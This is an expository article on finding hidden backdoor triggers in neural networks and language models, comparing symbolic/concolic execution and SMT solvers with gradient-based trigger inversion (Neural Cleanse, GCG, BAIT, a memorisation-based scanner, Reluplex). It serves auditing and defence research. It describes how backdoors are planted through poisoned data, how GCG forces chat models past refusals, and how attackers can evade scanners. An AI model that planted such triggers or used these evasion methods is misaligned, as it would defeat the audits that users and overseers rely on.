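# Constraint solving and concolic execution as ways to find hidden triggers in neural networks and language models

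## Hidden triggers and the search for inputs

A neural network can behave well on almost every input but badly on the few that contain a particular pattern. Researchers call this pattern a trigger. A backdoor is the trigger together with the hidden behaviour it activates. An attacker usually plants a backdoor by tampering with the training data, but someone with access to the trained model can also plant one by editing its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Whoever receives the model can run it as often as they like but doesn't know which inputs to try.

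Programmers face a milder form of this problem when software works for years and then crashes on one odd input. Computer scientists developed symbolic execution to find such inputs. It turns each path through a program into a formula about the input, and a constraint solver then uses the formula to compute an input that takes that path. Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") is a variant that works better on real programs. Both can find inputs that random testing would almost never hit, and on a small program they can prove that no others exist. Some verifiers for neural networks use the same kind of solver. It is an open question whether any of these tools can find triggers in a model, or rule them out, more completely than gradient search. Gradient search changes an input step by step, using the model's derivatives to find changes that raise a chosen score.

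### Two backdoored models

In the standard example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They added copies of stop-sign images to the training set, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labelled those copies as speed limits. On clean images the network had an average accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean images. It classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed limits. A real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office had the same effect. A customer who checks the network on ordinary photographs sees nothing wrong, because none of them contains a yellow square.

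A tokenizer cuts a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to the list at each position, in proportions that the model computes from the text. A small ordinary network then transforms each list separately. After the final layer, the model uses the list at the last position to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

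*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a backdoor in a small language model. The model is trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target so that the model agrees with the user. After training, a user who suggests Quito is told Lima, unless the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", in which case the model answers Quito. Accuracy without the phrase remains about 88%. The phrase is four tokens long, but an auditor does not know this, and with a vocabulary of 49,152 there are nearly six billion billion sequences of that length alone.

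Much larger models can carry backdoors too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the backdoor, which for the largest model was 0.00016% of the training tokens.

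A trigger can be something other than a fixed phrase. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of backdoored language models, defines a trigger as a phrase of one or more tokens, but it also includes models that react to a style, Gen-Z slang. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks triggered by small strings scattered over a conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning (training the model further). A search over prompts would not find the fine-tuning trigger in the model as delivered.

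### The input question and the trigger question

An auditor can put two different questions to a solver or to any other search method. The input question is whether any input exists on which the model misbehaves. The trigger question is whether one trigger exists that works on nearly all inputs. Write $N$ for the network, $A$ for the set of inputs under consideration, and $x[\tau]$ for the input $x$ with the trigger $\tau$ written over part of it. Then the two questions are

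$$\exists x \in A:\ N(x)\ \text{is bad} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \exists \tau\ \forall x \in A:\ N(x[\tau])\ \text{is bad.}$$

This form of the trigger question follows Wurm's *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), where the trigger is an image patch and "bad" means that the network outputs the attacker's chosen class.

The extra "for all" makes an answer much harder to confirm. An auditor can confirm an answer to the input question by running the model once on that input, but to confirm a trigger, the auditor would have to check every input that could carry it. Testing a thousand sample images only estimates how often the trigger works. The "for all" requirement is also stricter than most attackers need, since it would exclude the yellow square, which fails on about one stop sign in ten. Practical versions therefore replace "all" with a success rate.

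Neither question is about intent. Gu and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an image that make an honestly trained network misclassify it. They note that a single such change can work on many images, so a search can find a bad input, or even a working trigger, that nobody planted. Both questions also require an explicit definition of "bad". This is a class label for a sign classifier, but for a language model it has to be something the model computes, such as a particular token having the highest probability. An auditor who does not know what the backdoor does may not know which token to name.

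### How a solver finds one input in four billion

*BadNets* ended its abstract with the hope that researchers would develop tools for inspecting networks as they had for verifying and debugging software. What makes the software tools attractive is easiest to see on a program like this one, in which `x` is a 32-bit whole number:

```
void check(unsigned x) {
    unsigned y = 3 * x + 7;
    if (x > 100)
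        if (y == 1000)
            fail();
}
```

Only one of the 4,294,967,296 possible inputs makes the program fail, so a random tester has about one chance in four billion per try. Derivatives don't help either, because a function that is 1 when the program fails and 0 when it does not has zero slope at every other input. The distance between `y` and 1000 would be a more useful score because it has a slope to follow, but choosing that score requires first looking inside the program and finding the comparison.

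Symbolic execution does look inside. It runs the program with an unknown in place of `x`, so that after the first line `y` holds the expression 3*x* + 7 instead of a number. At each `if` it follows both sides and keeps, for each, a path condition: the formula an input must satisfy to go that way. As Cadar and Sen (2013), in *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing*, explain, the path condition starts out as "true" and gains one clause at every branch. The program above has three paths, with these conditions:

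- *x* ≤ 100
- *x* > 100 and 3*x* + 7 ≠ 1000
- *x* > 100 and 3*x* + 7 = 1000

The next step uses an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, where the theories are sets of rules such as those of integer arithmetic. Given a formula, the solver either finds values that satisfy it or proves that none exist, unless it runs out of time first. Kalhauge's course notes, *Concolic Execution*, show both outcomes with the solver Z3. It returns *a* = 11 for *a* > 10, but reports that no solution exists when *a* + 1 < 10 must also hold, so code that requires both conditions can never run. For the third condition in the list above, the solver returns *x* = 331, which is the failing input.

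Pure symbolic execution cannot continue past an operation that has no usable formula, such as a call to a library whose source code is missing. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) introduced the first concolic tester to get around this. The tester runs the program on an actual input and records the path condition along the way. Suppose the first input to `check` is 5. The run records *x* ≤ 100. The tester negates that clause, and the solver returns a number above 100, say 101. The run on 101 records *x* > 100 and 3*x* + 7 ≠ 1000. The tester keeps the first clause and negates the second, the solver returns 331, and the third run fails.

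A fast computer could try every value of a single 32-bit number, but trying every combination of two is impractical. One of the test programs in *DART* simulated an air-conditioning controller that fails only if it receives the message 3 and then the message 0, a chance of one in 2<sup>64</sup> for random inputs. Random search ran for hours without finding the failure, while DART found it on its seventh run, in less than a second. DART also found ways to crash 65% of the roughly 600 functions that other programs can call in oSIP, an open-source library for internet telephony.

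A planted trigger in a model resembles the comparison with 1000 in that ordinary inputs never reach it, but the information that defines it is somewhere in the weights. The same approach might therefore carry over to models. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit acts somewhat like a branch, even though a typical network has no `if` statements.

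### Sound, complete, and coverage of what

A verifier is sound if it never declares a behaviour absent when it is present. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the behaviour absent or finds a counterexample, a concrete input that causes the behaviour. A sound verifier that is not complete will sometimes return "unknown". Random testing and gradient search never prove absence, so the behaviour may still be present when they find nothing.

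DART shows how the two properties come apart. Godefroid and colleagues prove three things about it. If it reports a bug, some input really does cause the failure. If it stops without reporting one, no such input exists and it has exercised every path. Otherwise it runs forever. They demonstrate the proof of absence on a function that fails only if *x* = *y* and *y* = *x* + 10. After two runs the only path left has a condition with no solution, and DART stops. The guarantee depends on two flags, which DART clears whenever it meets an expression that its solver cannot handle, such as the product of two unknowns. Once a flag is down it no longer claims to have seen everything, and goes on trying random inputs. So DART is sound as defined above, but not complete. (The *DART* paper itself uses "sound" for something else, namely that every reported error is real.)

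Coverage is the share of some list of things, such as lines, paths or inputs, that a search has accounted for, and the figure means little without the list. On `check`, the inputs 5 and 101 together execute every line except the call to `fail()` and take two of the three paths. Two runs are a tiny share of all possible inputs, but each run's path condition covers every input that satisfies it. The condition from the run on 5 covers 101 inputs, the one from the run on 101 covers 4,294,967,194, and the third path has exactly one, so three runs and a solver account for every input. High line coverage is a much weaker guarantee. Cadar and Sen report that KLEE, a widely used symbolic executor, generated tests that reached on average over 90% of the lines in 89 standard Unix utilities. That is impressive for testing, but the tests could still miss a bug that needs one particular value on a line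 they have already run.

### What goes wrong on ordinary software

The number of paths can grow too fast to explore them all, because each independent branch can double it. Forty `if` statements in a row can produce over a trillion paths. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) names loops and function calls as the main causes. Every pass through a loop acts as one more branch, and if the input determines when the loop ends, the number of paths may be unlimited. DART had this problem with a program of about 400 lines that implements an authentication protocol. Exploring one step of interaction took 5 runs, two steps took 85 and three took 6,260. At four steps, DART found an attack after 328,459 runs and 18 minutes.

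Real programs have somewhat fewer feasible paths than the worst case, since many combinations of branches contradict each other. In experiments that Cadar and Sen cite, often fewer than 20% of the branches that depended on the input could go both ways. A tool can also merge paths by writing both sides of a branch into one formula, which can reduce 2<sup>N</sup> paths through a loop to one. This moves the difficulty to the solver, which then has to work through the alternatives in the formula.

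Solvers also fail on some formulas. Suppose a branch tests whether *x* equals the remainder of *y*² on division by 50, and the solver cannot handle products of unknowns. A concolic tester can substitute the value that *y* had in the last run, say 7, and solve *x* = 49. That gets it past the branch, but it misses any path that needs a different *y*. Hash functions, which scramble their input so that nobody can easily work backwards from the result, are harder. If the program compares the hash of the input with a stored number, substituting a value for the input leaves nothing to solve for. Solvers also struggle with floating-point formulas (those about fractional numbers as computers store them), which matters here because most of what a neural network does is floating-point arithmetic. Luo, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Agentic Concolic Execution* that existing solvers are slow on these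 formulas even at moderate size, and that adapting KLEE to floating-point numbers took its developers more than ten months.

*Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of security applications, still ranks constraint solving as the main bottleneck and describes the remedies for path explosion as partial. Most recent work that combines language models with concolic execution uses the model to ease these bottlenecks when testing ordinary software, rather than searching the model itself for triggers. Examples include work by Luo and colleagues, *Large Language Model-Driven Concolic Execution for Highly Structured Test Input Generation* (Tu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (Eslamimehr, 2026).

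## Gradient search for triggers

A neural network computes its output through a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple functions such as ReLU, so a computer can calculate how fast the output would change if any one number in the input changed slightly. These rates are the derivatives, and together they form the gradient. Most published searches for triggers use the gradient to adjust a random starting trigger until the model misbehaves. This method, called trigger inversion, needs neither a solver nor a list of the network's paths.

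### Images

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known version for image classifiers. Making an ordinary network classify every photograph as a stop sign requires repainting a large part of each photograph, but in a backdoored network a small patch is enough. If the attacker's patch sends every image to one class, the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than the patch, so a class that needs an unusually small change is suspect. The auditor needs the network and some correctly labelled images, but not the poisoned training data.

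The method describes a trigger by two grids of numbers. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pixel the trigger covers, and the pattern $p$ holds the trigger's colours. Stamping the trigger on an image $x$ gives $(1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot p$. For a suspected target class $t$, the search then looks for

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x}\ \ell\big(t,\ N((1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot p)\big)\ +\ \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

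The loss $\ell$ is large when the network $N$ gives class $t$ a low probability. The sum over the auditor's clean images replaces the "for all" in the trigger question. The last term penalizes size, where $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's entries, roughly the number of pixels covered, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without this term, the search could put a whole stop sign over every photograph, which would work on a clean network too. Each step computes the derivative of the whole expression with respect to every entry of $m$ and $p$, then shifts each entry slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

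The auditor repeats this for every class and compares the sizes of the resulting triggers. Each trigger gets an anomaly index, which is the distance between its size and the median size, divided by the scaled median absolute deviation. The median absolute deviation is the median of these distances, and *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) multiplies it by a constant of 1.4826. An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor if the trigger is smaller than the median. On one backdoored traffic-sign network, the median size was 64.5 and the scaled deviation was 13.2. The trigger for class 33 had a size of 16.1, which gives an index of about 3.7.

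This works only if the real trigger is small and most classes are clean. It also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, points out that methods of this kind miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search can miss even the simple patches it was designed to find, because it can get stuck in a local minimum, a candidate that every small change makes worse although a better one exists elsewhere. It can also find a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, one reconstructed trigger looked like an actual airplane, and the network answered "airplane". Conversely, in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), Neural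 Cleanse found no class with an index above 2, although the researchers had planted backdoors in several.

### From pixels to tokens

The derivative with respect to a token is undefined because there is nothing between the token "cat" and the token "dog", whereas a pixel can get slightly brighter. Derivatives do exist for a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. A relaxation can get around the problem by letting the search move the embeddings freely and then picking the nearest real tokens. PEZ, one of the earlier methods, does this at every step. However, a point between tokens can have an excellent score while the nearest token has a poor one.

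Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found a more reliable way, which they called greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). They developed it to make chat models answer requests that the models normally refuse, but the algorithm works for any output that the user can write down in advance. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model produces that target text:

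$$L(\tau) = -\log P(\text{target text} \mid \text{prompt with } \tau).$$

GCG writes each token of the trigger as a "one-hot" vector, which has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table of embeddings gives the token's embedding. The multiplication would work just as well with fractions, so the loss has a derivative with respect to every entry. Write $g_v$ for the derivative belonging to token $v$ at some position. Replacing the current token $a$ there by $v$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the loss should change by about $g_v - g_a$. One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every possible replacement at every position. The search then goes as follows:

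1. Compute the derivatives at each position of the current trigger.
2. For each position, shortlist the *k* tokens with the most negative derivatives.
3. Draw *B* replacements at random from the shortlists, each changing a single position, and run the model on all of them to get their true losses.
4. Keep the replacement with the lowest loss and start again.

A ten-token trigger with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 320,000 possible single-token replacements. With *k* = 256, the shortlists hold 2,560 of them, and with *B* = 512, the model runs on only a fifth of those. The trial in step 3 is necessary because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, so its estimate for replacing a whole token can be badly wrong. To find a trigger that works on many prompts, GCG adds up their losses. It starts with one prompt and adds another each time the current trigger works on all the prompts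 so far.

In a test on the chat model Vicuna, GCG made the model produce the exact target text for 88 of 100 targets. AutoPrompt, an older method that tries replacements at only one position per step, did so for 25, while PEZ and another relaxation-based method, GBDA, produced no exact matches. Nobody had planted a backdoor in Vicuna for these targets. A powerful search can therefore find strings that control a model even when it has no planted trigger, so finding such a string doesn't show that someone planted one.

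### Two competitions with planted triggers

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested how well such searches recover triggers that are known to exist. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers fine-tuned language models of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters to contain 1,000 backdoors each, with ten triggers for each of 100 target texts. Contestants received the model, all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80, using at most two days of computing on an A100 graphics processor.

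The organisers measured two things. Recall takes each planted trigger, finds the submitted string most like it and scores the overlap in wording from 0 to 1. The second measure, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, scores how closely the model's output matches the target when it receives a submitted string. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for several methods:

| Method | Recall | Attack success |
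|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT, a forerunner of GCG | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA, which searches prompt and output together | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winners could make the model produce almost any target, but their strings barely resembled the planted triggers. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 from shared words alone. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a participant's retrospective on the challenge, puts the best result 0.027 above random guessing.

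Contestants could also force the targets without derivatives, using simple evolutionary algorithms that mutate strings and keep the best. Recall was low because the planted triggers were often not local optima. When contestants started a search at a planted trigger, it often moved to a nearby string that produced the target with even higher probability. The organisers tried to correct this in the models for the final round, where the search needed more steps but still often found a better string. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other scores, but none singled out the planted triggers.

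In a 2024 competition at the SaTML conference, contestants had to find a single string that would work on every prompt, a task closer to a real audit. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) trained five versions of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended with a secret string, which was different for each version. They poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong. Contestants did not know the strings, but they had a second model that scored how safe an answer was, and they searched for suffixes of 5 to 15 tokens that made this score as low as possible. The average scores, summed over the five models, came to 12.0 with no suffix and −37.7 with the planted strings. The best of the 12 entries reached −33.4, and the second −29.7.

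The second-placed entrant, Krystof Mitka, recovered one planted string exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark. Mitka looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between one model and the other four, then searched for the best order, without following a gradient on the trigger. This worked because all five models started from the same base, and training had moved the embeddings of each model's trigger tokens further than most others. The organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English also helped in guessing missing pieces. The winning team used the same comparison to cut the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, which made even random search practical.

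For two of the models, the winners could also use derivatives to choose a shortlist of 1,024 tokens. The strings they found this way shared no tokens with the planted triggers, and one made its model's answers more harmful than the planted trigger did. So where the method was clearly guided by gradients, it found substitutes for the planted triggers. Comparing embeddings was much better at recovering the planted triggers, but it requires several copies of a model that differ mainly in their triggers, and Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor is unlikely to have these.

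### Scanners from 2025 and 2026

Both competitions told contestants what the bad behaviour was. An auditor with a downloaded model usually doesn't know, and this matters far more for text than for images. Neural Cleanse can try every class, with a search time that grows with the number of classes. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32,000<sup>7</sup> possible seven-token outputs. In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid this enumeration by searching for the trigger and the target output together. They looked for a trigger that makes the model give the same answer to different prompts, fixing the answer one token at a time. On a backdoored Llama-2-7B, the losses of four optimisers, including GCG, swung up and down over 1,000 steps, and the search found neither the trigger nor the target. A likely reason is that each new output token changes what the trigger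 has to achieve, so progress on one token can undo progress on another.

BAIT reconstructs the target answer instead of the trigger. A model trained on a fixed malicious answer tends to produce the rest of it when given the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of harmless prompts and compares the continuations. For most tokens these depend on the prompt, but after the first token of a planted answer, the model continues with the same text every time. BAIT flags the model if the average probability of such a text exceeds 0.9.

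Shen and colleagues compared the methods by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. BAIT averaged 0.98 and GCG 0.62. BAIT also classified all 20 larger models correctly, some with 70 billion parameters. But it works only if the backdoor has a more or less fixed output. An attacker can also weaken the tie between the target's tokens by scattering some of them through harmless training answers. When Shen and colleagues did this with 20% or more of the training examples poisoned, the score fell below 0.9 while the trigger still worked at least 91% of the time.

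Other work has improved the search for the trigger itself, mainly on text classifiers, where an auditor can again try every class as the target. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested several methods on versions of Qwen3 and Flan-T5 with up to a few billion parameters. Older methods recovered a one-token trigger in some settings but did much worse on a three-token phrase, where the paper's own discrete search had its largest advantage. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write triggers, which avoids taking derivatives on tokens. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to output its own trigger.

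#### Reconstructing triggers from memorised text

Microsoft's scanner starts from the observation that language models memorise some of their training data. If the poisoned examples are among the memorised ones, the model may simply print the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message and let it continue. They do this with 510 different settings for how the software picks each token. The output contains many training examples, clean and poisoned, and a clustering step extracts the fragments that keep recurring. The scanner then cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and gives each a loss, averaged over a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$:

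$$L(\tau)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(\tau,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(\tau,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(\tau,p)\big].$$

Each term measures a change that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when a trigger was present. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the prompt positions attend little to the trigger, since backdoored models process the trigger largely on its own. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model assigns most of the probability to a few next tokens, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the answer it would normally give becomes improbable. The Greek letters are fixed weights. The scanner only runs the model forwards, without computing derivatives. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers.

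The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models, from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with a backdoor that produces one fixed hostile sentence, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains a certain date, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. For most of the detected models, it returned the planted trigger or a large part of it, but for one of the insecure-code models it returned a string that worked but looked nothing like the trigger. It missed models when the clustering step failed to isolate the trigger or when the trigger was not in the top ten.

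These recovery results are much better than those of any gradient method in the 2023 challenge, though on an easier kind of backdoor. Each fine-tuned model had one trigger, and in the fixed-sentence task half of the fine-tuning examples contained it, so the model had many chances to memorise it. It is unclear whether a model would also leak a trigger from the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues hid in a whole pretraining set, and Bullwinkel and colleagues restrict their claims to backdoors from fine-tuning. The scanner needs no description of the target while it searches, but its final check depends on the type of behaviour. For the fixed sentence, it measured how similar the answers were to each other, and for the code, it used a program that looks for security flaws.

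The approach also gets less useful material from the model when the trigger is a meaning that can be worded in many ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one, a question about a book title, was related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the backdoor. This tested only the leak, with a single sampling setting, and not Microsoft's full procedure. Qin, Hua and colleagues use gradients to look for triggers of this sort. They assume that the auditor knows the bad action, and they search for a direction in the model's internal numbers, instead of a string, that causes that action. Then they try to interpret the direction. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

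### Why the search goes wrong

A gradient search gets no guidance from a sharp trigger. Suppose a single unit in a network detects a four-token trigger by counting how many positions hold the right token, subtracting 3.5 and applying a ReLU. With all four tokens right, the unit outputs 0.5 and switches on the backdoor. With three or fewer, both its output and its derivative are zero, so the gradient through this unit is the same whether the search has three tokens right or none. GCG's shortlist is then no better than a random list for finding the backdoor, and a search with three tokens right completes the trigger only if the missing token happens to be among the replacements it tries. The comparison with 1000 in the program `check` had the same effect.

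Many planted triggers are less sharp than this. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models random subsets of the trigger's tokens, and in the smallest model a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The versions of Phi-4-mini were harder to set off with partial triggers. Where near misses have some effect, a search can use them to move toward the trigger, but an attacker can prevent this by training the model to give harmless answers to near misses. Some of the backdoors in the BAIT experiments used this technique, so that neither half of a two-part trigger worked alone. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) shows the resulting difficulty. Its score ranked the true trigger above every other candidate tested, but a greedy search on that score never reached the trigger because the score was largely flat everywhere else.

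Even when a search has a gradient to follow, it may find a string other than the planted trigger. In two 7-billion-parameter chat models, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words the attacker never used could activate a planted backdoor. Other strings produce the target output for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. For example, a search for triggers that produce the label "positive" will soon find the word "magnificent", so *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) excludes tokens that naturally favour the target. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), weak triggers were hard to distinguish from harmless sequences to which the model assigned very high probability, so catching more of the triggers meant accepting more false alarms.

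How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, since any string that brings out the hidden behaviour is enough to expose the model. That is reasonable when no model without a backdoor would show the behaviour, such as answering every question with the same hostile sentence. The argument is much weaker when the behaviour is complying with a harmful request, because GCG can find strings that make models without a backdoor comply too. An auditor also needs the original trigger to find out who planted it, or to block it, since filtering out a substitute leaves the original working.

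### What a failed search proves

A gradient search that finds no trigger does not prove that none exists. It has tried only a few thousand or a few million of a vast number of possible strings, and its derivatives describe the model only near those strings. Restarting from other random points improves the odds of success, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing how the score varies across strings. Unlike DART, gradient search never reaches a point where nothing is left to explore.

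A scanner's results on test models may not carry over to an attacker's model. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors, which is evidence about backdoors made in the same way, but an attacker can use a different method and run the scanner first to check whether it detects the backdoor. The five fixed-sentence models that the scanner missed had suspicion scores close to zero because none of the candidate strings changed their answers, yet each backdoor worked more than 95% of the time on prompts that contained the real trigger.

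## A neural network as a program with paths

A constraint solver needs the network written as a formula but, unlike a gradient search, does not need a slope to follow. Anyone who has the weights of a ReLU network can write down an exact formula for it.

A ReLU unit computes $z$, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs $y=\max(0,z)$. In a program, the second step would be `if (z > 0) y = z; else y = 0;`. The unit is on when $z$ is positive and off otherwise. An activation pattern records whether each unit is on or off for a given input, and corresponds to a path through a program.

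Within one activation pattern, the network is linear. Active units pass $z$ along unchanged and inactive units output zero, so each output is a sum of the inputs times fixed numbers, plus a constant. The path condition consists of one linear inequality per unit, either $z>0$ or $z\le 0$. The requirement that class 5 get the highest score is also a set of linear inequalities. A linear-programming solver can therefore either find an input that follows this activation pattern and gives class 5 the highest score, or prove that none exists, usually quickly even with thousands of variables.

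In some ways this is easier than testing ordinary software, because a network of this kind has no loops, hash functions or products of unknowns. Attention and softmax in language models, however, do not split into linear pieces like this. The difficulty is the number of branches. A run of the program `check` meets at most two, but every input to a network meets one at each unit, and $n$ units have $2^n$ combinations of on and off.

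### A spike and its four paths

Take a network with three ReLU units and one input $x$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.636)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.637)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.638)}{0.001}.$$

The output is zero up to 0.636, rises to 1 at 0.637, and returns to zero at 0.638. If an output of 0.5 or more counts as bad, a random input has a one in a thousand chance of producing a bad output. The derivative is zero on 99.8% of the interval, so a gradient search that starts there does not move.

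Three units have eight on/off combinations, but four of them are impossible. For example, the second unit cannot be on while the first is off, because $x$ would have to be above 0.637 and at most 0.636. The other four cover the whole interval:

| Units that are on | Inputs | Output | Where the output is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 0.636 | 0 | nowhere |
| first | 0.636 < *x* ≤ 0.637 | 1000*x* − 636 | from 0.6365 |
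| first and second | 0.637 < *x* ≤ 0.638 | 638 − 1000*x* | up to 0.6375 |
| all three | 0.638 < *x* ≤ 1 | 0 | nowhere |

The table proves that the bad inputs are exactly those from 0.6365 to 0.6375. Rounding errors aside, finding a spike a million times narrower this way would take no more work, whereas random testing would need a million times as many tries.

Now give the network $d$ inputs with a spike on each, and add a unit that responds only if all the spikes fire together:

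$$g(x_1,\dots,x_d)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(x_1)+\dots+f(x_d)-(d-1)\big).$$

No spike is higher than 1, so if any spike is zero, the sum is at most $d-1$ and the output is zero. The trigger region therefore fits inside a box with sides of 0.002. For $d=4$, the region takes up less than 0.002<sup>4</sup> of the input space, or 16 parts per trillion.

The spikes do not share inputs, so each can be in any of its four patterns independently of the others. This gives $4^d$ patterns before counting the final unit. For $d=4$ there are 256, and a solver can check them all in moments and return the trigger with a proof that there is no other. For $d=20$ there are about 1.1 trillion, and checking them at a thousand per second would take 35 years.

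A solver can take a shortcut on this network. It first proves that each spike has a maximum of 1, which means that $g$ reaches 0.5 only when every spike is at least 0.5. It can then solve for each input separately, which takes about 80 small problems for $d=20$. The shortcut works because each spike depends only on its own input, whereas the first-layer units of a typical image classifier share pixels. Practical solvers still use the general idea of ruling out many patterns together.

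### Case splits and Reluplex

The most direct way to describe a ReLU unit to an SMT solver is as a choice between two cases:

$$(z\ge 0\ \wedge\ y=z)\ \vee\ (z<0\ \wedge\ y=0).$$

The symbols ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or". Each unit adds one formula of this fixed size, so the formula for the whole network grows only in proportion to the network's size, as Wurm notes. But the solver may have to try both sides of every "or", producing up to $2^n$ linear problems. Katz, Barrett and colleagues report in *Reluplex* (2017) that this also happens in practice, so the direct approach is feasible only for very small networks.

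Their own solver, also called Reluplex, puts off the choice for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, which starts with values that break some of the constraints and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after, and lets them be inconsistent for a while. In the paper's example, a network computes ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) for $x$ between 0 and 1, and the question is whether the output can be between 0.5 and 1. The search goes like this:

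1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two units, so Reluplex raises the first unit's "after" value to 0.5.
3. That unit now has 0 before the ReLU and 0.5 after it, which is wrong. Reluplex raises the "before" value to 0.5.
4. The "before" value must equal the input, so the input becomes 0.5.
5. The second unit's "before" value must be minus the input, so it becomes −0.5. Its "after" value is already 0, as it should be.

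Everything is now consistent, so $x=0.5$ is an answer. Reluplex never had to try the on and off cases separately. It splits a unit into those cases only after five attempts to repair it. It also keeps tightening the upper and lower limits on each variable, and if a limit shows that a unit must be on or off, that unit needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the limits to determine the rest.

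Reluplex was tested on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. On eight simple problems with a four-hour limit for each, the SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

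It then proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. This took just under eight hours in total and about 1,240 splits per network, compared with 2<sup>300</sup> conceivable patterns. Checking another property took 50 hours and 548,496 splits on a single network, and a check of a third property timed out. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It checks the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

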